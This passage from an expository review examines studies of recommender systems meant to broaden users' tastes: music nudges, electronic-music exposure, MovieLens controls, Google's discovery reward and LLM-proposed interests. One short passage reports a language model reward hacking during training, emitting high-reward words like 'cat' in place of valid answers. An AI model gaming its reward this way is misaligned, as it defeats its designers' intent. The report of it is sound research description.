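Martijn Willemsen, who had worked on the diversified film lists, and Yu Liang built a tool that helps Spotify users explore a music genre. A person picks one of 13 genres, such as classical or reggae, and the tool makes a playlist by scoring each song in the genre as

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{match with the person's taste} + (1-w) \times \text{typicality of the genre}$$

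The match score compares the song's energy, mood, danceability and acousticness with those of the songs the person plays most. A slider sets w, the weight on match, and typicality gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Suppose a fan of dance music explores classical music. A brisk orchestral piece scores 0.9 for match and 0.3 for typicality, and a slow string quartet scores 0.4 and 0.8. With w at 0.8, the orchestral piece ranks first, with 0.78 to the quartet's 0.48. With w at 0.2, the quartet ranks first, with 0.72 to the orchestral piece's 0.42.

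Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, built on a single-session experiment they had published the year before. The earlier experiment tested nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer people without taking any option away. People tended to pick genres close to their own taste, but they picked more distant ones when those were at the top of the list. A slider's default position also influenced where people left it. But people judged their playlists without listening to them, and one session is too short for tastes to change.

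For the 2022 study, the researchers paid Spotify users for four short sessions over six weeks. Everyone chose a genre from a list with the most distant ones at the top, and classical was the most popular choice. The researchers then randomly gave each person a first playlist that leaned toward either songs typical of the genre (w = 0.2) or songs like the person's own favorites (w = 0.8). Participants could not adjust this playlist. After a week, they got the slider and a chart comparing the playlist with the genre and with their own taste, and made a new playlist. They did this again in the next two sessions. In all, 338 people completed the first two sessions and 251 completed all four.

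The first playlist had a small effect on the distance people chose later. Those who started with the typical playlist set the slider 0.08 lower in the second session, although the two starting playlists were 0.6 apart. The effect faded in later sessions. On average, people ended up around 0.6, a little toward their own taste, though many moved the slider a long way from one session to the next.

Listeners who had picked a genre far from their usual taste found the typical playlist more satisfying and more helpful than the personalized one. For nearby genres, the choice of playlist made little difference. Liang and Willemsen's result suggests that a large first step can work well, at least for people who have said they want to explore. A dance music fan who asks for classical music may be disappointed by the classical pieces that sound most like dance music. Still, it seems natural to introduce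 people to unfamiliar music gently, and *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) proposes a gradual approach, in contrast to tools that begin with songs representative of the new genre.

### Whether the listeners' taste moved

To look for a change in taste, Liang and Willemsen compared the songs people played most on Spotify at the start of the study with those at the final session. The later songs were on average 0.034 closer to the chosen genre, a statistically significant but small change. By the same measure, the playlists people made with the tool were on average roughly 0.3 to 0.6 away from their taste. The shift was larger for people whose first playlist had been typical of the genre, even though the effect on their slider settings had faded.

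The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't establish that the tool caused the overall movement. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* reports that listeners explore in bursts and seasonal cycles on their own. Participants also tended to choose genres far from what they were then playing, and if their listening that month was unusually far from the genre, it would probably have moved back toward it without the tool. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't separate the tool's effect from outside influences.

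Random assignment rules out these explanations for the difference between the two starting playlists. But the researchers saved each playlist to the person's Spotify account and asked them to listen to it, so the assigned songs could have entered the list of most-played songs. That could explain the difference, because the typical playlist contained songs closer to the genre and would have moved the list further toward it. It would also explain why people who used Spotify less often showed larger changes than daily listeners, since an assigned playlist makes up more of what they play.

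The final measurement also came while people were still taking part, so it doesn't show whether anyone kept listening to classical music after the sessions and payments stopped.

### Electronic music every weekday

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2024) comes closer to testing whether exploration has lasting effects. The researchers recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. During the 12-week study, participants listened as usual for the first four weeks, then heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday for the next four. The researchers followed them for a final four weeks without the mixes to see whether any effects lasted.

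Half the participants heard a different kind of electronic music each day, including ambient, techno and electroacoustic. The other half heard only trance, which is fast, danceable and close to the stereotype of electronic music. In both groups, each mix contained four similar excerpts, because the researchers thought abrupt changes within three minutes would annoy people. The experiment therefore varied diversity across the month, unlike the studies of book and film lists, which varied it within one list.

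The researchers analyzed the answers of 94 people. The table shows some of the results. The top two rows cover the month of listening, and each of the other rows gives the measurement from before the mixes, followed by the one from a month after they stopped.

| Measure | Varied group | Trance group |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the day's full playlist (median) | 15 | 9 |
| Plays of the day's full playlist (median) | 11.5 | 3.5 |
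| Open to an hour or more of electronic music a week | 73% → 86% | 76% → 82% |
| Would listen to electronic music while running | 73% → 68% | 62% → 76% |
| Agreement that electronic music is a varied genre (1 to 5) | 3.0 → 4.2 | 3.2 → 3.9 |

The researchers measured openness by asking whether people would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each yes added a point, for a score from 0 to 5. Openness rose slightly across both groups, but after correction for multiple tests the p-value was 0.10 just after the month of listening and 0.16 a month later. In the preprint of the same study, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) had reported a p-value of 0.05 just after the month of listening and concluded that openness rises with exposure, then decays quickly when exposure stops. These p-values are weak evidence for both the rise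 and the decay.

The abstract also says that diversity increases openness, but the results don't support this. Openness rose only 0.1 points more in the varied group than in the trance group, with a standard error of 0.27. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 points in favor of trance to 0.6 in favor of variety. The median score was already 4 before anyone heard a mix, which left little room for it to rise. The people least open to electronic music had probably declined to join a study that required listening to it for a month.

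Another attitude measure used reaction times. Participants pressed keys to sort pleasant words, unpleasant words and names of electronic genres, and faster sorting when the genres shared a key with the pleasant words counted as a positive association. Scores became slightly less positive overall and more people scored near neutral, which Porcaro and colleagues describe as listeners letting go of positive and negative attachments. But an individual's scores at different times correlated at only about 0.3, and when a measure is that unstable, extreme scores tend to move toward the middle even if attitudes don't change. The mixes also came without genre labels, so a participant who enjoyed a mix of vaporwave had no reason to react differently to the word "vaporwave".

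The clearest lasting changes were in what people believed about the genre. Before the study, 79 percent of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. Just after the mixes and again a month later, only about half did, while the trance group's answers hardly changed. The trance group became more convinced that electronic music was good for running. Both groups came to see the genre as more varied, and the varied group's view changed more. However, people reported their earlier opinion on that question from memory at the end of the study, so the starting figures are less reliable.

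So people learned about the music they heard, whether or not hearing it changed how much of it they wanted to hear. In the preprint, Porcaro and colleagues compare this with a recommender for shapes. Someone who sees only squares, even in many colors, will think that all shapes are squares, while someone who also sees circles and triangles knows they exist and may or may not choose them. This knowledge could matter for breadth available, since a person who doesn't know that quiet electronic music exists is unlikely to search for it.

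The evidence about behavior is weaker. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks for no extra pay, and the varied group did so more often, even after some of the mixes they had disliked most. This suggests, as did the surveys of shoppers and film viewers, that people can be curious about things they don't enjoy. But these clicks came right after a mix, during the paid study.

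The researchers planned to record everything participants played on Spotify, but technical problems left them with usable logs from only 66 accounts. Over the 12 weeks, these participants each played about 56 electronic tracks out of nearly 1,500 tracks in total, and most of the electronic tracks were house or mainstream dance music. The researchers used the logs to describe listening habits, not to test whether they changed, so the study can't show whether a month of varied electronic music led anyone to listen to more of it afterward. Porcaro and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they hadn't aimed for a drastic change in habits, because recommenders should not manipulate listeners toward particular artists or genres.

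### A broad row and a slider on MovieLens

The music studies paid people to explore, whereas *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) offered exploration to people who were already using MovieLens for their own purposes. The researchers first interviewed 17 active users. Most had at some point felt that the recommendations were too narrow, but of the ten who expressed an attitude toward this, six were neutral, since narrow suggestions can be useful too. The most popular ideas for new features were a row of broader recommendations and a slider to set how broad they should be.

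To build both, the researchers sorted every film on the site into 24 groups of similar films, based on the films' tags. The broad row contained the film with the highest predicted rating from each group. The slider had five levels, from films in five similar groups at level 1 to films in all 24 at level 5, and started at level 3. For six weeks in late 2022, each of 1,859 active users had the broad row, the row with the slider, or no change. The researchers then removed the new features and followed all the users for another three months.

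They also split users into halves by how varied their past ratings were. The table shows the averages for the less varied half during the experiment and in the three months after it.

| Measure | No change | Broad row | Broad row and slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins per month | 5.7, then 4.3 | 7.0, then 5.7 | 8.3, then 6.2 |
| Film pages opened per session | 2.0, then 1.7 | 2.0, then 2.1 | 1.7, then 2.4 |
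| Variety of films rated | 0.37, then 0.45 | 0.38, then 0.44 | 0.34, then 0.43 |

The new features brought these users back to the site more often, even after the features had disappeared. But they didn't significantly change the variety of films that people rated in either half. Ratings are an imperfect record of viewing, since people also rate films they saw years ago, but their variety was the study's most direct measure of how widely people watched.

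Sun and colleagues conclude that the slider had a lasting effect on exploration in the less varied half, because these users opened more film pages after the experiment than the comparison group, which saw no change (p = 0.047). I would be cautious about this conclusion, since these users had opened fewer pages than the comparison group while they had the slider.

 

The study also involved 84 comparisons, across seven measures, two halves, two periods and three pairs of versions. By chance alone, about eight would fall below p = 0.1, the loosest threshold the researchers marked as significant, and they report 14. The increase in logins is the most convincing result because it appeared both during and after the experiment.

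The division of users into halves by the variety of their past ratings is doubtful too. Among users who saw no change, the less varied half rated slightly more varied films than the other half, both during and after the experiment. If past variety didn't predict later variety, comparing the halves shows little about how narrow and broad viewers respond. With that caution, the broad row led the more varied half to rate more films, but after the experiment these users added fewer films to their wish lists than the comparison group did.

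At the end, 219 people answered a survey. In a regression, the broad row alone was associated with higher satisfaction than the row with the slider, though average satisfaction differed by only about 0.1 points or less on a five-point scale. Sun and colleagues infer that people would rather receive varied recommendations than adjust a slider to get them. The comparison group provides a check on such answers. Its members had been told that their top recommendations might differ, although nothing had changed. In the more varied half, they still rated their satisfaction with "the changes" at 3.5, compared with 3.7 for people with the new row.

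### Setting the distance for each person

A system could also choose a different distance for each person. *Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Dingjan, 2020) tested this with 43 users of Muziekweb, a Dutch public music library that encourages people to broaden their taste. One method personalized where unfamiliar albums appeared among familiar ones on the page. The other matched how adventurous those albums were to the person's willingness to explore and knowledge of different genres. Dingjan concluded that both methods worked. Participants picked among pages of albums and marked the ones that didn't fit, so the experiment is much better evidence of what people will accept from a library than of what they come to like.

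Claims about how much exploration people want should be tested on real people. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) presents a film recommender with a setting for exploration, but its test users were simulated by a language model, which read a viewing history and picked one of two lists. The abstract reports that 72.7 percent of long-term users preferred the exploratory lists. The share fell as low as 37.7 percent in other versions of the test, with longer lists or shorter histories. The simulated users never operated the setting, so the test does not show whether people benefit from having control.

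### Telling a feed what to show

Large platforms now let people describe what they want, and Trattner (2026) discusses several of these controls in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. A language model interprets what they write, and the recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram has topic controls. TikTok lets people filter keywords and adjust topics, but adjusting a topic doesn't remove it entirely.

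A written request can be much more specific than a slider. A person can ask for more local news and fewer disaster videos, which specifies what kind of change they want as well as how much. But Meta combines such requests with the signals it already uses, and Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when a request conflicts with what the person does next.

Trattner describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep returning to the illness. Suppose the reader asks it to stop, and the system counts this request as 20 points against the topic and each related article opened as one point in favor. After 21 articles, the topic returns, although the reader never withdrew the request.

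Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the person changes it. The effect of a softer request to see less of something can change with the person's behavior, as long as the platform makes this clear. Platforms should also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and explain what they will recommend instead. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go partway toward this by recommending that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects.

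The principle is easiest to apply when someone wants less of a topic, because a feed has plenty of other things to show. It is harder to apply when someone asks to explore. If a person asks for documentaries and then skips every one, a system that keeps honoring the request fills the page with things she doesn't watch, but a system that follows her behavior returns her to what she was trying to get away from.

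In Liang and Willemsen's study, the share of participants who said they had played their playlist at least twice fell from 86 percent for the first playlist to 55 percent for the third, and the share who had deleted a song rose from about 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. Yet participants rated the later playlists as more helpful for exploring the genre and closer to their taste. A recommender trained on plays would have treated the later playlists as worse. An assistant would do better to ask the person whether the request still stands than to guess from their behavior or ratings, though each question takes some effort to answer.

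### Who should set the distance

The best argument for relying on defaults is that few people use controls. MovieLens users had named the slider as one of the features they most wanted, and everyone in the experiment was an active user. Yet over six weeks, people who had the slider used it an average of only 0.9 times in the more varied half and 0.7 times in the other. A service that depends on such a control to broaden what people see will not broaden it for most of them. Controls also add decisions, which research on choice overload suggests can burden people who are unsure what they want.

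Designers also can't avoid choosing a default. A slider needs a starting position, and a recommender with no setting for breadth still provides some level of it, usually whatever maximizes predicted engagement. Trattner wants stronger controls but agrees that they can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

The argument against defaults that encourage exploration is that people's choices follow a default whether or not they endorse it. Liang and Willemsen assigned the first playlists at random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes on average. The gap in their next slider settings therefore came from the playlists chosen for them. On MovieLens, the slider started at 3, and people who had it gave their preferred level as 3.2 on average. They may have liked a middling level or simply named the level they already had. Starting the slider at different levels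 for different people would have helped to separate these explanations.

A broad default will usually raise the variety of what people see, and perhaps of what they consume, even if they would have chosen something narrower after thinking about it. Anyone who rewards a system for breadth therefore can't tell from a measure of variety alone whether a person has discovered a new interest or just hasn't found how to change the default.

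But people can also learn from a default. Someone who has never heard much classical music can't easily say how far into it she wants to go, and a week with the typical playlist gave listeners some experience to base their next choice on. If people who start in different places later choose similar settings, the default probably hasn't kept them where they started. Liang and Willemsen's participants did roughly that, although 0.6 is close enough to the middle of the slider that some may have left it there for lack of a strong preference. A researcher also asked them to reconsider the setting every week or two. Nobody asks this on an ordinary service, so a default there could shape what people hear for much longer.

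## Google's rewards for discovering new interests

A default that broadens what people see applies whether or not they like the result. Google researchers tried to avoid this by rewarding a recommender for showing unfamiliar topics only when people responded well to them. Of the objectives large services have used, this is probably the closest to a reward for broadening someone's interests.

### A multiplier for unfamiliar topics

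Chen and colleagues at Google trained their recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Here each action is a recommendation. The return for recommending an item at step t is

$$R^{e}_t = \mathbf{1}[\,r_t > 0\,] \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}$$

where r is the user's measured response at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later responses count for less. An item earns credit for what the user goes on to enjoy afterward, but only if the user responded to the item itself.

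The discovery reward multiplies this return in some cases:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} c\,R^{e}_t & \text{if the item reveals a previously unknown interest} \\ R^{e}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the live test, c was 4, and an interest counted as unknown if the user had not engaged with the item's topic in the past week.

The multiplier sets how much appeal the recommender should give up for unfamiliarity. Suppose a viewer has a 40 percent chance of enjoying a video on a favorite topic and a 15 percent chance of enjoying one on an unfamiliar topic, and each earns a return of 1, before the multiplier, if she enjoys it. With a multiplier of 4 on the unfamiliar video, the expected returns are 0.40 and 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, so training favors the unfamiliar video. If her chance of enjoying the unfamiliar video were below 10 percent, training would favor the familiar one.

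Researchers in reinforcement learning often encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward. With a bonus of 0.5 for every unfamiliar video, the recommender would earn 0.5 for one that the viewer was certain to ignore, more than the 0.40 for a video on her favorite topic. Chen and colleagues chose to multiply the reward instead, because the recommender then earns nothing for an unfamiliar video that the viewer ignores.

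### Live tests of the discovery reward

The main alternative was an entropy bonus, which is the uniform push described in the first section. It trains the recommender to maximize

$$\text{expected return} + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

where π(a) is the probability of recommending item a. The entropy H is highest when all 10 million items are equally likely, so the bonus encourages the recommender to spread its recommendations regardless of who the user is. A larger α makes the push stronger.

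The table combines the tests on past data with the live results. Accuracy is for the top 50 recommendations.

| | Original recommender | Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | Discovery reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic diversity | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.860 |
| Serendipity | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Accuracy | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Live enjoyment | (comparison) | no significant gain | no gain, slightly worse | significant gain |

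The stronger entropy bonus and the discovery reward made recommendations equally diverse, but only the discovery reward increased enjoyment. It also brought users back to the platform on more days. Greater diversity alone therefore does not explain the gain.

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that serendipity explains it. But the stronger entropy bonus also reduced accuracy much more, so that comparison alone can't show whether serendipity or accuracy made the difference. The weaker bonus is a better comparison because its accuracy was almost the same as the discovery reward's. It barely changed serendipity and did not significantly increase enjoyment. This supports the researchers' hypothesis, though comparing a handful of versions isn't enough to establish it.

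Enjoyment could rise while accuracy fell because the accuracy test uses records of what people consumed under earlier recommendations. If a viewer would have loved a video about beekeeping but never saw one, recommending it counts as a mistake.

"Enjoyment" should be read with some caution, because Chen and colleagues say only that their main measure captures users' overall enjoyment of the platform, without saying what goes into it. The live recommender proposed hundreds of items, and a separate ranking system chose among these and items from other sources. The experiment therefore shows that the discovery reward helped as one part of a larger system, but not what would happen if the whole system were optimized for it.

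A version that defined surprise by content provider instead of topic made no difference to enjoyment, even though it had raised provider serendipity from 0.078 to 0.087 on past data. One likely reason is that a new provider often covers the same subject, as when someone who watches one food blogger is shown another. The two definitions looked about equally good on past data but had different effects on real users.

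### More topics each week

In a six-week live test, users whose recommender had the discovery reward engaged with more topics each week than the comparison group and spread their activity more evenly across them. Both differences grew during the test. Chen and colleagues call this growth a learning effect and suggest that users kept finding new topics.

This is some of the best evidence that a broadening reward can change what people consume, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. It doesn't show that tastes changed, since the feedback loop alone could widen the gap between the groups, as in YouTube's test of more varied pages. The researchers did not report what happened when the reward stopped. The case for a lasting change would be stronger if users had kept watching the new topics afterward, or searched for them.

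Chen and colleagues also tested supplementing the reward with a flag on each past item that had been both surprising and enjoyable, so that the recommender could more easily follow up on a new interest. In a two-week experiment, this further increased enjoyment and return visits. More people also went from being casual users, active on 1 to 4 days in two weeks, to being regular users, whom the researchers call core users.

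The researchers treat this conversion as a sign of a better long-term experience. But the comparison group in that experiment already had the discovery reward, so the result is evidence for adding the flag, not for the reward. People who visit an app more often are also not necessarily better off.

### New to the recommender

The discovery reward depends on what counts as an unknown interest. Chen and colleagues define serendipity as discovering interests unknown to the recommender, which the user may already know well.

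Suppose three people see a woodworking video on the platform for the first time, and all three enjoy it. The first has a workshop in his garage. The second has been meaning to take up woodworking for years. The third had never thought about it, but starts watching regularly. At the time of the recommendation, the recommender has the same record for all three, a topic missing from the user's history followed by a positive response, so it earns the same multiplier. The first man had a latent interest, meaning one the system had not yet observed. Only the third person clearly acquired a new interest.

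This distinction hardly matters to a company that wants people to enjoy its service, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reward a system for broadening people, because the system learned something about the first man without changing him. Researchers could separate the cases by asking people about their interests beforehand, or by withholding a topic from a random group and seeing how many find it anyway, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing either.

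The one-week window makes the problem worse. Under it, 19 percent of cases qualified for the multiplier, compared with 12 percent under a one-year window. The 7-point difference, more than a third of the supposed discoveries, came from topics the person had engaged with earlier in the year. Reviving a lapsed interest can be valuable, as it was for the person who rediscovered Taylor Swift, but it doesn't widen the range of a person's tastes.

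The short window also makes it possible for a recommender to drop a topic for eight days and then earn the multiplier by bringing it back, but the formula largely removes the incentive to do this. The return for each item adds up future rewards without their multipliers, so the recommender gets no credit today for a bonus it will earn next week. Adding up the multiplied rewards instead would create that incentive.

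### Why ordinary experiments miss the value of exploration

Exploration can also help people by finding good items that nobody has noticed, but this benefit is hard to measure. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary experiments on exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one, and argue that this is partly because of how the experiments are designed.

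In an ordinary experiment, a company splits its users into two groups that share the same catalog. Suppose the exploration group sees 100 unknown videos, of which 95 are dull and 5 are excellent. Once that group has found the excellent videos, the recommender starts showing those videos to the comparison group too. Only the exploration group sat through the dull videos, but both groups benefit from the discoveries, so the experiment mostly measures the downside of exploration. An exploration group of 5 percent of users also can't explore much of a catalog meant for everyone.

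Su and colleagues solve both problems by splitting the content along with the users. Each of the two groups gets a different 5 percent of users and 5 percent of the content, and users in neither group are recommended content from the other's share. To limit leaks further, they often keep all the videos from one provider in the same group.

They used this design on a large short-video platform. One group had the existing recommender, and the other, the exploration group, had one that reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video received a set number of positive interactions, it lost access to the reserved places and had to compete normally. The researchers counted only the interactions it received after that point. The table shows how many more videos reached each level of success in the exploration group.

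| Positive interactions after exploration | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

These are large effects. The increase of about half at each of the higher levels suggests that exploration found future hits as well as videos with a small following. The short-term gap also widened over time, because providers in the exploration group made more videos that became popular.

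But this evidence is about videos and doesn't show whether anyone's taste broadened. The system chose unknown videos that resembled what each person had already watched, so a fan of car repair could have received only obscure car repair videos. The table also doesn't show whether the newly successful videos drew attention away from others. Viewers have limited time, so some of these videos may have replaced ones that people would have liked just as much.

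### Removing part of the catalog

To test whether users benefit from a larger range of discoverable content, Su and colleagues shrank it, hiding a random part of the catalog from each user's recommendations for four weeks. The hidden part stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video was hidden from everyone.

They also kept the number of candidates constant, so that any loss would come from the smaller catalog and not from having fewer candidates to rank. If the experiment hid 20 percent of videos, the system collected 125 candidates instead of 100, leaving about 100 after the removal.

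The number of satisfied daily users fell at every level of removal, roughly in proportion to the reduction in discoverable content, and the losses grew over the four weeks. Satisfied daily users are people who have a satisfying interaction on the platform on a given day, according to a model that predicts answers to satisfaction surveys.

The experiment changed what a recommender could ever show a person, so it is closer to breadth available than most of the experiments described so far. It supports the modest conclusion that a recommender serves people better when it has more to choose from. Su and colleagues go further, arguing that exploration makes users more satisfied in the long term because it enlarges the discoverable catalog.

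That step is plausible but indirect. Random removal takes away favorites along with obscure videos, whereas exploration adds videos the system had overlooked. Losing a favorite may hurt users more than gaining a new option helps them. The researchers acknowledge that the relationship may hold only over a certain range and that growing the catalog may eventually bring little further benefit.

### Exploring where predictions are uncertain

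Su and colleagues also tested a more precise way to explore, called a neural linear bandit. An ordinary recommender ranks a video by its predicted appeal. The bandit instead draws a random score from

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\phi^{\top}\beta,\; \sigma^{2}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi\right)$$

where φ is a list of numbers describing the user and the video, and β holds the weights that turn it into a prediction. The second term is the variance, or spread, of the scores. It depends on Σ, which summarizes past data, and is large when the system has seen few similar cases.

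Suppose a familiar kind of video has an average score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new kind has an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The new kind will score higher about a quarter of the time. As the system collects data on the new kind, the standard deviation shrinks, and the new kind will rank above the familiar one only if people turn out to like it.

In a six-week experiment with an ordinary split of users, the bandit increased positive interactions with new videos by 1.2 to 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, and people responded positively to 1.25 percent more topics. If the average person engaged with 20 topics, that would be one additional topic for every four people.

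The researchers conjecture that discovering new interests may explain part of the rise in satisfaction. They also suggest that users of short videos may simply like fresh content. The system's predictions were more uncertain for new and unpopular videos, but about equally uncertain for active and inactive users. The system was therefore mainly exploring the catalog, and any broadening of people's interests was a side effect.

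Exploration can also improve the recommender. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues trained one model on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who hadn't. They used both models to make recommendations without further exploration. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied users more, and its advantage grew over three months. A company can therefore have good reasons to explore even if users' tastes don't broaden.

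### Language models that propose new interests

Google researchers began using language models to suggest what a person might become interested in next, because the models contain information about subjects from outside the platform and its feedback loop.

In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) sorted short videos into 761 topics, each with descriptive keywords. They gave Google's Gemini model two topics that a person had recently watched and asked for a new one. In their example, the two topics are buses and tropical fruit, and the new one is sharks and other sea life. An ordinary recommender then picks videos on the new topic that suit the person.

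Running a language model for every visit would be too slow and expensive, so the researchers calculated suggestions for all 761 × 761 = 579,121 pairs in advance. The live system only had to look them up in a table.

In live tests, this method showed people more videos on topics they had never engaged with than any existing recommender in the comparison, and its videos got positive feedback about as often as those from recommenders that stick to known tastes. More people watched videos on many different topics within a week, and total watch time rose. One of the existing recommenders was a novelty-enhanced model based on work by Chen and colleagues, which is good evidence that Google kept using a version of their approach after the experiments.

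However, the language model receives only two topics for each person, so it can propose as new something that the person watches every day.

Some of the language model's proposals also had no sensible connection to what people liked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, first tried to fix this by training the model directly on a reward based on predictions of users' reactions. The share of its answers in the correct format quickly fell from more than 99 percent to 2 percent, and it kept producing words that earned high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". This is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

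Anyone designing a reward for breadth risks the same failure. Rewarding a model for suggesting topics that people like can push it toward topics that nearly everyone likes, when the aim is to suggest something particular to one person.

The researchers then divided the work between two models. One proposes new topics and never trains on the reward. The other learns from how groups of users with similar histories responded to earlier proposals and picks the most promising topics from a pool five times larger than before. In live tests, people finished more of the recommended videos and engaged with more topics, while the share of unfamiliar videos fell slightly. Training the second model for twice as long gave a smaller improvement, probably because it had begun to memorize past reactions.

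Other systems use weaker definitions of discovery. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) defines a recommendation as serendipitous if it shares a broad topic with the last video but belongs to a different narrow one. By this standard, a video about croissants after one about sourdough could count, even for someone who watches baking videos all day. The system got more people to spend over ten minutes a day on the platform, and people engaged with more videos, but neither result shows that they engaged with more topics.

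Meta's results with a similar approach need the same caution. In *NEXT*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model that infers what someone will want to see after a particular video, such as the second part of a story. Watch time rose by 0.53 percent and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51 percent. The number of distinct videos can rise without people seeing new subjects, because the second part of a story counts as another video.

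### Similar rewards outside Google

Researchers at Taobao used a definition close to Google's. In *Bursting Filter Bubble*, Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest products that a person would click on in categories the app had not recently shown them. In a two-week test, unfamiliar products rose from 18.33 to 24.03 percent of those shown, and clicks on them rose by 29.56 percent. Total transactions fell by 0.71 percent.

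Over four months, Xi and colleagues compared the full system with a small group that had no serendipity features. Transactions were 0.98 percent higher with the full system. The two-week test measured a different change, because its comparison group already had some of these features, so the two results don't show that a short-term loss became a long-term gain.

The full system also increased the number of people who scrolled past more than 200 products by 3.04 percent. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a better experience. It may be, but people also scroll a long way when they can't find what they want.

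Spotify found larger changes in discovery. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment in which suggestions from a language model increased podcast streams outside people's usual habits by 5.4 percent. Among these, streams from shows new to the listener increased by 14.3 percent. Overall engagement and satisfaction did not fall.

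### Interests written out in words

The newest Google system, described in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and built for a large video platform, gives the language model more information about each person. The system groups a person's watch history into clusters and gives the model the titles of some videos from each. For each cluster, the model writes a short summary of the existing interest and proposes three related new ones. On each request, the system randomly picks one summarized interest and one new interest, and looks for videos that match them.

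In an experiment lasting over 30 days, the system produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.04% |
| Active users | +0.03% |
| Topics engaged with | +0.04% |
| Users with several lasting topics | +0.03% |

All four were statistically significant but very small. If the average person engaged with 20 topics, a 0.04 percent increase would mean one additional topic for every 125 people. That still adds up on a platform with billions of users, and Google had already heavily optimized the system used for comparison. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users.

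Wang and colleagues say these results prove that the system turns chance discoveries into lasting interests. Measuring lasting topics is an improvement on counting first clicks, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because everyone with the new system received recommendations from both the summaries and the exploratory suggestions. The researchers also note that random selection among interests can bring back old ones that the regular recommender had neglected, so some of the additional topics may have been revivals.

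They also surveyed thousands of users about the summaries. More than 80 percent said the summary closely matched the videos they had watched, and 71 percent were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject. The survey didn't cover the exploratory suggestions, so there is no comparable evidence that people wanted those.

The system might do better with a stronger language model. To save money and time, Google used a small model trained to imitate a larger one. An automated judge rated the small model's exploratory suggestions as slightly less creative than the larger model's, and a medium-sized model's as slightly more creative.

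### Whether ranking holds back unfamiliar videos

The language model only proposes interests, and a separate system decides which of the resulting videos people see. Videos from exploratory interests received 40.91 percent fewer impressions than videos from summarized interests. But once shown, they were 13.6 percent more likely to be watched.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system has trouble recognizing good unfamiliar videos. If so, showing more of them would help users. But the ranking system had already selected the exploratory videos that people saw, so their success doesn't show how the rejected ones would have done.

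Suppose the system finds 100 videos for each kind of interest. It shows 50 from the summarized interests, and people watch 20 of them, or 40 percent. It shows only the 30 most promising exploratory videos, and people watch 14, or 47 percent. The higher rate among these 30 doesn't establish whether people would watch the next 20 exploratory videos just as often or ignore nearly all of them.

In the actual experiment, the higher watch rate also didn't make up for the smaller number of impressions. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.591 × 1.136 = 0.67, so exploratory interests produced about a third fewer watches than summarized ones.

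Evidence from Taobao's video feed weighs against the researchers' explanation. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that their ranking system overestimated clicks on videos from unfamiliar categories by about 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for familiar categories. When they added randomly chosen unfamiliar videos to the feed, the number of new categories people encountered barely changed, and total views fell slightly, though not significantly.

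They had more success with unfamiliar videos that the ranking system had scored highly in the past 30 days but never had room to show. Showing these raised the number of new categories people encountered by 3.47 percent and the number of videos watched to the end by 2.62 percent. The best unfamiliar videos were therefore worth showing, even though the system overrated unfamiliar videos in general.

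Google's ranking system may have the opposite fault, since the two platforms differ. Google could test this directly by showing people a random sample of the exploratory videos that the system rejects, and comparing how often they watch those with how often they watch the familiar videos the system would have shown instead.

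## A sleep campaign that increased video watching

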